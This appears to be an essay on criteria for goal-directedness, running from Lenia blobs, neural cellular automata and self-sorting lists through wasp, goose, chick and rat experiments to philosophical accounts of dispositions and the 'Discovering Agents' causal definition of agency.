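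Cool and colleagues interpret the blob's goal as keeping its form. The rules treat all directions alike, so the blob can keep its form on any heading, and after a disturbance it may recover its form but move in a new direction. It can thus avoid a region without anything in the simulation representing danger. They call this avoidance agnosiophobia, fear of the unknown. They also say that a blob is not guaranteed to turn away from the blind region rather than towards it, and that which way it turns is a fixed property of each blob that could have been otherwise.

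If form is the target, three of the four blobs keep it through some changes of environment by moving differently. They would probably pass the locking test too, since a blob held to its old heading would go on into a region that can kill it. But a tennis ball thrown at a wall also keeps its form, changes its heading and would be crushed if something kept driving it forwards. It even shows the link between turning and distortion. A ball that meets a frictionless wall at 10 degrees turns through 20 degrees and 3 per cent of its kinetic energy goes into squashing it, while a ball that hits the wall head-on turns through 180 degrees and all of its kinetic energy goes into squashing it.

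The comparison isn't exact. The ball's rebound follows from elasticity, while no general law of Lenia makes a blob turn, and S1s mostly doesn't. O2u also begins to turn before it reaches the blind region, because its cells average over some distance, though two magnets that repel each other also change course before they touch. Still, neither the ball nor the blob is heading anywhere in particular, so neither has to get around an obstacle to reach a place beyond it, as Romeo did.

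Cool and colleagues object to Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium condition because it would exclude Lenia however varied its behaviour. They suggest grading all systems, starting with the ball in a bowl, by features of their attractors, such as how many ways a system can change while staying in its attractor and whether disturbances move it in those ways. A marble in a long, level trough can move along the bottom without leaving its attractor, and a diagonal push up the side makes it do so, because it rolls back down to a different point. It should therefore get a higher grade than a marble in a bowl, though hardly anyone would think it closer to having a goal. Cool and colleagues leave open whether such features are enough to measure goal-directedness.

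### Training a picture to hold its shape

Lenia's rules come from a search for interesting patterns. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) instead chose a pattern, such as a picture of a lizard, and trained a rule to produce it. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Levin had written to Mordvintsev, a Google researcher, after seeing his work on images made with neural networks.

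Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one gives its opacity, which also marks whether the cell is alive, and the other twelve have no fixed meaning. A small neural network with about 8,000 adjustable numbers works out how each cell should change, given its own contents and those of the eight cells around it. In the notation of *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026), the rule is

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + f_\theta(X_i^t),$$

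where $x_i^t$ is the content of cell $i$ at step $t$, $X_i^t$ is that of its neighbourhood, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Every cell uses the same network, but at each step a random half of the cells skip their update.

Mordvintsev and colleagues first trained the network to turn a single living cell into the picture after a certain number of steps. It learned to do this, but when they let the simulation run longer, some pictures died out, some kept growing and only a few were nearly stable. The training had rewarded producing the picture at the right moment, which doesn't require the picture to be an attractor.

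A rule that updates a single number shows what was missing. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t + a - b\,x_t$, and train $a$ and $b$ so that $x$ goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, $x$ reaches exactly 1, but ten steps later it reaches 2. If training also includes runs that start at 1 and must end at 1, then $a$ must equal $b$. If both are 0.5, the distance from 1 halves at every step, so $x$ gets within 0.001 of 1 in ten steps and stays there.

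The researchers did the same for the picture by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids, all of which began as a single living cell. In each training round, they drew a few grids from the pool, replaced the one least like the picture with a fresh single cell, and ran the rule. They then adjusted the network to bring the results closer to the picture and put those results back in the pool. Later rounds therefore often started from finished or half-finished pictures, so the network had to learn to hold and correct a picture as well as grow one. Including a fresh cell in each round kept the network from losing the ability to grow the picture from the start.

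In the one-number rule, anything that reaches 1 from 0 and stays there will also return to 1 from any other value. This is not guaranteed for a grid with thousands of numbers. When Mordvintsev and colleagues cut a half or a central square out of finished pictures, models trained with the same settings responded quite differently from one another. The lizard regrew well without being trained to. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) likewise reports that an automaton trained on a single texture repairs it without extra training. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), which grew structures out of blocks in the game Minecraft, found that without such training a tree cut in half regrew to some extent, but working machines regrew less.

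To make repair more reliable, the researchers erased random circles from three of the eight grids in each round. The trained pictures also recovered from kinds of damage that had not occurred in training, such as missing rectangles. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) repeated the training with a picture of about 500 living cells, which grew in roughly 50 steps and also rebuilt itself after local damage.

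Mordvintsev and colleagues accurately describe damage training as enlarging the basin of attraction. Erasing a circle sets the numbers in some cells to zero and leaves the rule unchanged. Unlike cutting a worm, it removes no machinery, because an empty cell can use the whole network as soon as a neighbour is alive. Kosoy's objection to Flint applies here too. The picture returns because the damage left the system inside a basin, which we know was produced by training.

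### Changing the rule

Mordvintsev and colleagues did make one change to the rule. Each cell uses a pair of fixed filters to detect how its neighbours' values change in two perpendicular directions. When the researchers rotated both filters in every cell, the trained network grew a rotated lizard without retraining.

The target survived if it is described as a lizard at any angle, but not if it is described as an upright lizard. In either case, nothing compensated for the change. Each cell does what it did before relative to its filters, so the whole picture turns with them. This is surprising only because the cells sit on a square grid, which doesn't look the same after a rotation, and the network was trained with the filters in one position. Turning the filters is like turning the dial on a thermostat, since one simple change, made identically in every cell, gives the lizard a new direction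 to face.

The researchers did not alter the trained numbers. In the one-number rule, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the endpoint from 1 to 1.1, as tilting a bowl moves a marble. The real network might do better or worse, but it was not trained to handle such changes, because every run in a given round used the same network throughout. Training could include them, for example by randomly disturbing a few of the 8,000 numbers in each run. If the lizard then kept its shape after new disturbances, researchers could look for what in the network had changed to make up for them.

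Cool and colleagues didn't vary $K$, $G$ or $\Delta t$ either. Chan's original survey of Lenia maps the range of parameters in which a given kind of blob can live, and suggests that outside that range the blob would die, spread or turn into something else. Within the range a blob might keep a similar form, but by Cool and colleagues' measure even a modest change of shape would probably count as a failure to recover.

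### Numbers that sort themselves

The third study broke some of the parts that carry out the rule. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took standard methods for putting a list of numbers in order and let each number act for itself. In their version of bubble sort, a number compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order. In their version of selection sort, each number aims first for the leftmost place and swaps into it if the occupant is larger. Otherwise it aims one place further right. (A third method, insertion sort, also swaps neighbours.)

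They then made some numbers "frozen". A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. These are changes of mechanism, since for the rest of the run some parts of the system no longer do what the rule tells them. The average count of numbers smaller than the one before them, at the end of 100 runs, was:

| Frozen numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
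|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The self-moving versions made fewer errors than the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the numbers can temporarily move away from their goal to get around a defect. They call this ability delayed gratification and compare it to James's contrast between the magnet and Romeo.

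With bubble sort, however, the errors are what we would expect if the other numbers never got past an immovable one. Only neighbours can swap, so an immovable number divides the list into two parts that sort separately. Suppose it sits in position $j$ of a random list of 100. It causes an error on its left unless it is the largest of the first $j$ numbers, which has a chance of $1/j$. Averaged over all positions, this gives 0.95 errors on the left, and by symmetry 0.95 on the right, or 1.90 in total. The same calculation for two and three immovable numbers gives 3.67 and 5.35. These totals are very close to the figures in the table, so the other numbers stop at the immovable one, as James's filings stop at the card.

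Selection sort does get round a frozen number, because its numbers can swap over any distance. In one of the paper's examples, a 3 can't take third place because a frozen number is there, so it takes fourth place, and the others sort themselves around it. If the 3 had kept trying for third place, it would have stayed out of order. With one frozen number, one error is also the best possible result, unless that number is already in its right place. This is modest compensation, and it comes from the part of the rule that makes a number try the next place along.

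The evidence for delayed gratification depends on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues use the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before, counting the first number as correct. By this measure, the list 2, 4, 1, 3 scores 75 per cent. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which scores 50 per cent. Two more swaps complete the sort. The score fell before it rose, although nothing was frozen.

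Another measure instead counts all pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. For the same list, this count goes from three to two, one and zero. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces the count by exactly one, so by this measure bubble sort never moves further from a sorted list, with or without frozen numbers.

The reported averages are consistent with this. Bubble sort's delayed gratification score rose from 0.24 with nothing frozen to 0.37 with three frozen numbers. Insertion sort's rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and selection sort, the one that gets past immovable defects, showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rise proves the retreats are a response to barriers, not random wandering. But bubble and insertion sort get most of their scores without barriers, and the extra retreats don't get bubble sort past the barriers.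 Zhang and colleagues also say that the numbers follow their rules "with no feedback" and never check whether a swap succeeded. *Truth Bubbles*, an amateur's notebook, applied the same measures to radix sort, which orders numbers one digit at a time, and got delayed gratification scores of 80 to 100 per cent. The notebook includes a warning that its short lists of 16 numbers and other choices may have inflated the scores.

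Other criticism concerns what happened when Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that followed different methods. Numbers that shared a method tended to cluster partway through the sort. For bubble and selection sort, the share of matching neighbours rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72, compared with peaks between 0.57 and 0.65 in control runs where both groups actually used the same method. Hall (2026), in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of the podcast ToKCast, disputed Levin's account of this work. According to a forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, Hall argues that once each number acts for itself, one is no longer studying the familiar algorithm, and that simple local rules are well known to produce unplanned patterns. That seems right about the clustering. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that it occurs because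 selection sort gets its numbers into place faster, needing about 1,100 swaps where bubble sort needs about 2,450. Hall's objection matters less for the frozen numbers, because the invariance criterion applies to any system being tested, however it was made.

The mixed lists also tested a change of rule. Every mixture sorted itself completely when all the numbers were sorting in the same direction. This required no compensation for the change, because none of the three methods swaps numbers in a list that is already in order, just as the square-root program stops in the same place whatever its step size. When one group sorted upwards and the other downwards, no mixture sorted completely. The lists began about half sorted and settled with 38, 43 or 74 per cent of their numbers in order, depending on which methods were mixed.

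## Animals whose actions stop having their usual effect

Some animals don't seem to check the results of their actions, just as the rules for the self-sorting numbers include no check on whether a swap succeeded. A wasp, a goose or a chick may go on with a routine after an experimenter has made it useless. The invariance criterion seemed too generous when applied to thermostats and chemical mixtures. It may also be too strict, because a hungry chick can fail it, and hardly anyone would say that the chick has no goal.

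### The wasp and the cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it in a burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. In a well-known story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, and she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. The experimenter moves the cricket forty times, and she does the same thing each time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether human choices might be just as mechanical.

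*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote told by Dennett and Hofstadter to a 1963 popular book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer. Wooldridge probably found it in *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells and two co-authors. The same paragraph of that book describes an American wasp that dragged her prey straight into her burrow after it had been moved a few times, but Wooldridge left this out.

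The original observer was the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, the ethologists Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner, and the biologist Jane Brockmann all repeated his test, sometimes with wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers. Keijzer reports these results:

| Observer | What the wasps did when the prey kept moving |
|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times. In another colony, wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three tries. |
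| The Peckhams, 1900 | A single wasp dropped the visit after about four repeats on two days and after seven on another. |
| Baerends, 1941 | Wasps repeated the visit up to 20 times, then dropped it. |
| Teschner, 1959 | Wasps of one species never repeated it more than three or four times. |
| Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 took the prey straight in, 5 stopped searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons. |

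Endless repetition does happen, then, but many wasps break out of it, and Fabre himself had reported both results.

Even a wasp that never varies her routine compensates better than the story suggests, because she finds the cricket and brings it back each time it moves. Suppose that something moves the cricket with probability $q$ on each visit. She then needs $1/(1-q)$ visits on average, which is about 1.1 if $q$ is a tenth and 2 if it is a half. She fails indefinitely only if $q = 1$, when the experimenter moves the cricket on every visit. Brockmann ended the full procedure by putting the prey back where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always took it in.

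The visit to the burrow is also useful. Some wasps drag their prey in backwards, so they need to go inside first to turn round. Parasites may have got into the burrow, and Brockmann thought that prey pulled in carelessly could get stuck. Teschner watched one wasp whose burrow was on a slope so steep that her caterpillar slid away without his moving it. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and slowed it with her legs while she turned.

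Keijzer suggests that people keep retelling the story partly because they stop seeing something as an agent once they can control it. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes no longer looked alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. This effect is also a reason to apply the invariance criterion cautiously. Every animal will fail under some alteration, and finding that alteration can make the animal seem like a mere mechanism, even if it copes with nearly all others.

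### An egg that has gone

The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described in 1938 how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She hooks her bill over the far side of the egg and pulls the egg back towards her. The egg tends to roll off to one side, so she moves her bill from side to side to keep it in line. If an experimenter takes the egg away after she has begun, she keeps pulling her empty bill back to the nest.

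A goose pulling an egg back to her nest finishes the pull even if the egg is removed, but her sideways movements stop once there is no egg to steady. They also stop when she pulls in a wooden cylinder, which rolls straight. The sideways movements respond to the egg from moment to moment, and by the locking test only they compensate for anything during the pull. But a goose that loses an egg halfway will often see it lying outside the nest once she has settled, and reach for it again. Whether she counts as a mechanism with a fixed routine or as an animal that gets her egg back therefore depends on whether the test lasts for one pull or several minutes.

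### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Hungry chicks did worse than the goose when walking towards food began to drive it away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a movable food cup. Photocells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick, half as far for half of the chicks and twice as far for the others.

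If the cup moves $g$ centimetres for each centimetre that the chick moves, a chick that starts at a distance $d_0$ and walks $s$ towards the cup ends up at a distance

$$d = d_0 - (1 - g)\,s.$$

With $g = \tfrac12$, the cup moves half as far as the chick in the same direction, so a chick that starts 20 centimetres away has to walk 40 centimetres to reach it. With $g = 2$, the cup moves twice as far as the chick, so walking 20 centimetres towards the cup leaves it 40 centimetres away. The chick can reach the cup only by walking away from it. After the chick walks 20 centimetres away, the cup has moved 40 centimetres in the same direction and caught up.

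Suppose a chick always walks towards the cup at speed $Kd$, where $d$ is its distance from the cup, and the cup moves away at $g$ times the chick's speed. Then $d' = -K(1-g)\,d$, so the distance shrinks if $g$ is below 1 and grows if $g$ is above 1. In the same way, a heating controller wired to a cooler drives the temperature further from its target. Hershberger was testing William Powers's theory that animals act as feedback controllers of this sort. If Powers was right, reversing the sign of the feedback should be enough to disable the chick's control.

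The chicks were four days old when training began and had hardly walked anywhere, because Hershberger kept them in small cages that were dark for all but five minutes of each hour. They first learned to eat from the cup while it stood still. Each chick then had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others everything the chick could see moved with it. The share of successful trials was:

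| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything the chick could see | 94% | 22% |

On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and all four groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks in the reversed runway were hungry enough and fast enough. They also had no trouble with a moving cup, but they could not cope when approaching the food drove it away. Half of those whose whole surroundings moved twice as far never succeeded four times in a row, even when they started 7.6 centimetres from the cup.

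When only the cup moved, the chicks improved for a while and then got worse. A piece of shiny tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to it, turn round and eat. With practice they began to turn too early, and once they faced the cup they chased it away. Eventually this happened on most trials. Hershberger thought that the tape and the food had become rival goals.

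One chick, No. 3, found a way to reach the food by using a piece of tape on the wall above the cup, which moved with the rest of his surroundings. He stood sideways in the runway with his head up and sidestepped until the tape was directly in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials. If he lowered his head too early, he chased the cup like the others, but he soon went back to sidestepping.

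Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach but not which muscles to use, since its legs automatically do whatever normally makes the chosen thing loom larger. He noted that a system like Ashby's homeostat could in principle recover from the reversal by reorganising itself, but that his chicks hadn't. In his view, even No. 3 had reorganised the task rather than itself. But No. 3 reached the food by ignoring the sight of it, and that meets the criterion. If the target is food, this chick passed, while most of the others in its position failed.

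The other chicks still seem to have had a goal, since they ran after the cup, sometimes so fast that they slipped and fell. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued from the experiment that a chick's approach to food doesn't rest on a belief that approaching brings food nearer, because such a belief would have changed when it stopped being true. A chick can therefore have a target without treating its approach as a means to it. But the chicks were very young, and a hundred trials may not have been enough for them to learn. People who draw while watching their hand in a mirror also make mistakes at first and improve with practice.

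### Rats that swam a maze and then ran it

Rats can still reach a familiar destination when every movement that takes them there has to change. In an experiment published in 1930, Donald Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to a platform with food on it. When he drained the maze, the rats ran to the platform with almost no errors. Swimming and running take different movements, so the rats must have learned something that could guide either. This was evidence against the view, held by many psychologists at the time, that learning a maze meant learning a chain of muscle movements, each setting off the next.

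Macfarlane's rats pass the locking test easily, since swimming strokes would get them nowhere on a dry floor. But this doesn't show whether they had learned where the food was or only a series of turns, because a rat could follow "left, then right" in water or on land. Rats can certainly come to rely on fixed movements. When earlier experimenters shortened the runways of a maze their rats knew well, some of the rats ran straight into the end wall.

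Mark Packard and James McGaugh separated the two possibilities in 1996 with a cross-shaped maze. They trained each rat from the same starting arm, with food always in, say, the arm to its left, and then started it from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned the food's place should now turn right, while one that had learned a response should turn left again. After about a week of training, most rats went to the food's usual place, but after another week, most repeated the old turn.

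The rats with two weeks of training still knew the place. When Packard and McGaugh temporarily silenced the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, these rats went back to choosing the place over the learned turn. Damage to the mechanism usually threatens an animal's target, but here shutting down part of the mechanism brought the target back. Longer training doesn't always favour the learned turn. Rats that have to escape from water to a hidden platform can begin with fixed turns and later switch to the place.

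### Two laboratory tests

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced the standard test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after the rats ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. Later, all the rats got the lever again, but no food. Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

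Withholding the food is essential because a rat that still got pellets could press the lever, taste something nasty and gradually stop without knowing what pressing is for. With no pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever gives these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

The other test breaks the link between action and outcome. In the simplest measure of that link, the experimenter compares the chance of the outcome $O$ in a short interval with the action $A$ and without it:

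$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A).$$

If a press brings water 5 per cent of the time and water never comes otherwise, $\Delta P = 0.05$. If water also comes 5 per cent of the time when the rat doesn't press, $\Delta P = 0$ and pressing is pointless, although each press pays exactly as well as before. Lynn Hammond showed in 1980 that thirsty rats press less under the second arrangement. They might merely have been too busy drinking. To rule that out, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods and then gave one of the foods free. The rats cut back more on the action that earned that food. (A formal causal version of this test also exists for software.)

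Researchers in this tradition call an action goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge of what the action causes and on how much the animal currently wants the result. This definition differs from the invariance criterion. The contingency test changes the environment, and a rat that gives up a useless lever and collects its water elsewhere keeps its target by acting differently. Devaluation instead changes how much the animal wants the target. A rat that stops pressing for food that made it ill has abandoned its target, so strictly it fails the criterion, although it has done the most sensible thing available. The criterion needs to allow for agents that drop a target because it is no longer worth having.

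### Why well-trained rats can fail

In 1982 Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The usual explanation is that practice links the situation directly to the response, so the sight of the lever sets off the press regardless of the pellets' value.

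Dickinson's version of this explanation depends on whether the rat has a chance to notice that pressing more brings more food. Suppose a pellet becomes available at random about once a minute, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses 10 times a minute then gets a pellet every 66 seconds on average, and a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets one every 62 seconds, so tripling the effort brings only 6 per cent more food. If each press instead has a one in twenty chance of delivering a pellet, tripling the effort triples the food. Dickinson, Adams and a colleague found in 1983 that rats trained with a fixed chance per press responded to devaluation, while rats trained with the timed pellets did not. Long training may also make rats stop responding to devaluation, because a well-trained rat presses at such a steady rate that it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

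This account also explains why having a choice protects against habit. A rat with two levers that deliver different foods presses only one at a time, so it keeps experiencing how its choice of lever changes the food it gets. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained this way were still sensitive to devaluation after long practice, while rats with a single action were not.

As in the cross maze, the older knowledge survives after the habit forms. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross reported that temporarily silencing a small region at the front of the brain made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Overtraining produces habits less reliably in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in volunteers by giving them more practice.

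The most awkward case for the criterion combines a habit with a reversed link between action and result, as in the looking-glass runway. Dickinson and colleagues reported in 1998 that after long training, rats failed to learn to hold back when each lever press postponed the food, although less practised rats did learn. Pigeons do something similar with very little training. David and Harriet Williams found in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food on that trial.

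The same rat can therefore pass one day and fail three weeks later, or pass with two levers and fail with one, so neither result describes the rat as a whole. This fits *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, in which Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water and gets deeper as the water flows. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and they look for the animal's own standards in how its many habits depend on each other.

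### A cat at an empty mousehole

Each of these tests involves an animal's response when something gets in the way. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1963 that an animal can also have a goal that it never reaches. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but there is no mouse. Nothing in the crouching shows that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird. As with the salmon and the dried-up stream, there seems to be no basis for applying Nagel's marks of plasticity and persistence, because there is no outcome that the cat keeps reaching.

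*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) examines the most obvious repair, on which the cat's crouching aims at catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it, adjusting to the mouse's movements as necessary. This condition doesn't mention goals or intentions, so it would still explain goal-directedness in plainer terms.

Tugby argues that this repair runs into the same troubles as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen under certain conditions. One might say that a wire is live if and only if current would flow through a conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, which philosophers call a fink, that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live, yet no current would flow. In the cat's case, the fink is an owner who would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared.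 The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it was not after one.

David Lewis amended the definition of dispositions to deal with finks, by requiring that the thing keep the relevant internal properties long enough for the effect to occur. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if its state of mind stayed the same for the next minute. But some obstacles prevent the effect without changing those properties. For example, a pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent one. Similarly, a hawk might hunt where strange shadows always spoil its aim. It would still be trying to kill prey, but it would never succeed, however long its state of mind stayed the same.

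The definition is also too broad. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because the sound would annoy a neighbour so much that he would come over and tear it up. Scheffler had already noticed the same problem for goals. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone to it, so the definition implies that it was crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

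The claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle prevented it is informative only if we can say what counts as an obstacle. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that would prevent the catch, the claim is true of everything, even a marble, because its inability to chase mice would count as an obstacle.

The invariance criterion has the same weakness, because it also depends on where a system would end up. The tester can exclude empty holes from the range $P$, along with salmon and strange shadows. But the tester needs a rule for what to exclude, because the cat fails without one, and a rule that excludes whatever stops the system being tested would let every system pass.

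Tugby thinks past attempts at such a definition have gone badly enough to justify trying something else, though he doesn't claim to have shown that none could work. He follows the many philosophers of dispositions who, in the same position, came to treat dispositions, or powers, as real properties of things, which explain the facts about what would happen instead of consisting in them. So the wire is live whether or not a fink is waiting. On this view, goal-directedness is a power of complex systems that can manifest from many starting points and despite obstacles. A power is directed at its effect even if the effect never occurs, so the cat at the empty hole needs no special treatment.

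Philosophers disagree about what this pointing is. Some liken it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others describe it as a relation between properties, or as a basic state of being directed at an end. Tugby describes all three views without choosing one here. He admits that if goal-directedness takes only a little plasticity and persistence, most or all powers may be goal-directed, and the marble might again count. He also isn't sure that the account can handle impossible goals, such as trisecting every angle with ruler and compasses.

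Barandiaran and Rama allow for failure in a different way. They require that an action start in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy, and end in a meaningful way, which can mean succeeding or giving up for a reason connected with the goal. Brockmann's five wasps that stopped searching could meet these requirements, but the goose that finishes her pull without an egg doesn't, at least during that pull.

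Treating goals as powers doesn't tell anyone which goal the cat has, so an experimenter still has to see what the cat does under various conditions. Devaluation works well for this because it doesn't require the animal to succeed. Adams and Dickinson ran their final test without any food and could still tell which pellets the rats were pressing for. One could in principle make one cat ill after eating mouse and another ill after drinking cream, then watch both at the empty hole. If the first cat spends less time there than the second, the crouching was for mice. Finks could spoil this test too, but unlike a definition, a test only has to work most of the time. It might also fail with a cat that had sat at the same hole every evening for years, which might go on crouching there out of habit even if it no longer wanted mice.

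## Trained software in altered environments

Rats that press a lever less once pressing becomes pointless are adjusting to a change in what their actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adjustment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. The definition is used mainly to analyse programs that learn their policies by training.

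Kenton and colleagues compare a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one.

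The object-level variables in each round are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which sets how it depends on earlier variables. $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, $\tilde U$ is the cheese's distribution $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. Picking up the mouse and putting it down on the left changes an object-level variable in one round. Melting the ice changes a mechanism variable in every round, so the mouse has a chance to learn about the change.

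If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Its advantage over going left is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

With the values above, going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left, so that $q = 0.1$, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. It will also go left if $p$ falls to 0.25, because it then usually slides the wrong way. But if $p$ falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds more often, at 58 per cent against 42, so the mouse has no reason to change. An experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

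For each pair of variables, the discovery algorithm holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it ever does, the algorithm draws an arrow between them. For the mouse, this gives arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$, and one from each mechanism to its own variable. It also gives two arrows between mechanisms, because the policy $\tilde D$ responds to both the ice and the cheese's distribution.

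The algorithm then cuts connections to work out whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake or as a means to something else. An arrow into the policy is "terminal" if the policy still responds when the variable at the other end can no longer affect anything further along, but stops responding when the mouse's own choice can no longer affect anything.

The cheese meets both conditions. Nothing is downstream of $U$, so there is nothing to cut there. Setting $p = 0.5$ cuts off the mouse's choice, because its position then no longer depends on which way it goes. Going right then has no advantage whatever $q$ is, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's distribution. The ice does not meet both conditions, because the mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. If $q = 0.5$, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either side, so its position no longer affects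 $U$ and it stops responding to the slipperiness.

A second algorithm turns these arrows into a diagram of the agent. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent values, if a terminal arrow points out of its mechanism. Here $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is neither. If there are no terminal arrows, the system contains no agent.

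Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses its best policy after every change, and another is that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule at all. Without these assumptions, the procedure can find agents that aren't there. It could also be slow. A reader asked about the cost under a forum post that summarised the work, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), and zac_kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables. That is the number of pairs, but the algorithm as written may also have to try every combination of settings of the other variables. Twenty variables with two values each make 380 ordered pairs, with up to 262,144 combinations for each. (Faster methods exist if one can assume more about the system.)

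### The policy and the process that made it

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it doesn't adapt if someone changes its heater so that it cools the room. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat and its creation process together do count as an agent.

They treat reinforcement learning the same way. In this kind of training, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its policy to earn more. If someone changes how the actions work and trains the program again, it ends up with a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Engineers often freeze the policy when training ends. A frozen policy can't change when its actions start to have different effects, so it generally isn't an agent by this definition, however skilful it is.

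Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The difficulty is that this also applies to nearly everything people make. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If the model includes all of these, the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer as a decision that aims at correct readings. Kenton and colleagues think this is reasonable because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer.

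By the same reasoning, the marble in gimbals is a decision too, since its maker would have mounted it differently if ships moved differently. Counting the creation process distinguishes a designed thing from a rock that happens to fit a pipe, but not a thermostat from a mouse. The second distinction is harder, and the invariance criterion also has trouble with it.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about an environment it can't fully observe, and its behaviour as a solution to a problem there, regardless of how the machine was created. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical form of such problems.) One odd result is that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as acting on its surroundings, though the actions exist only in the interpretation.

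### What counts as a policy

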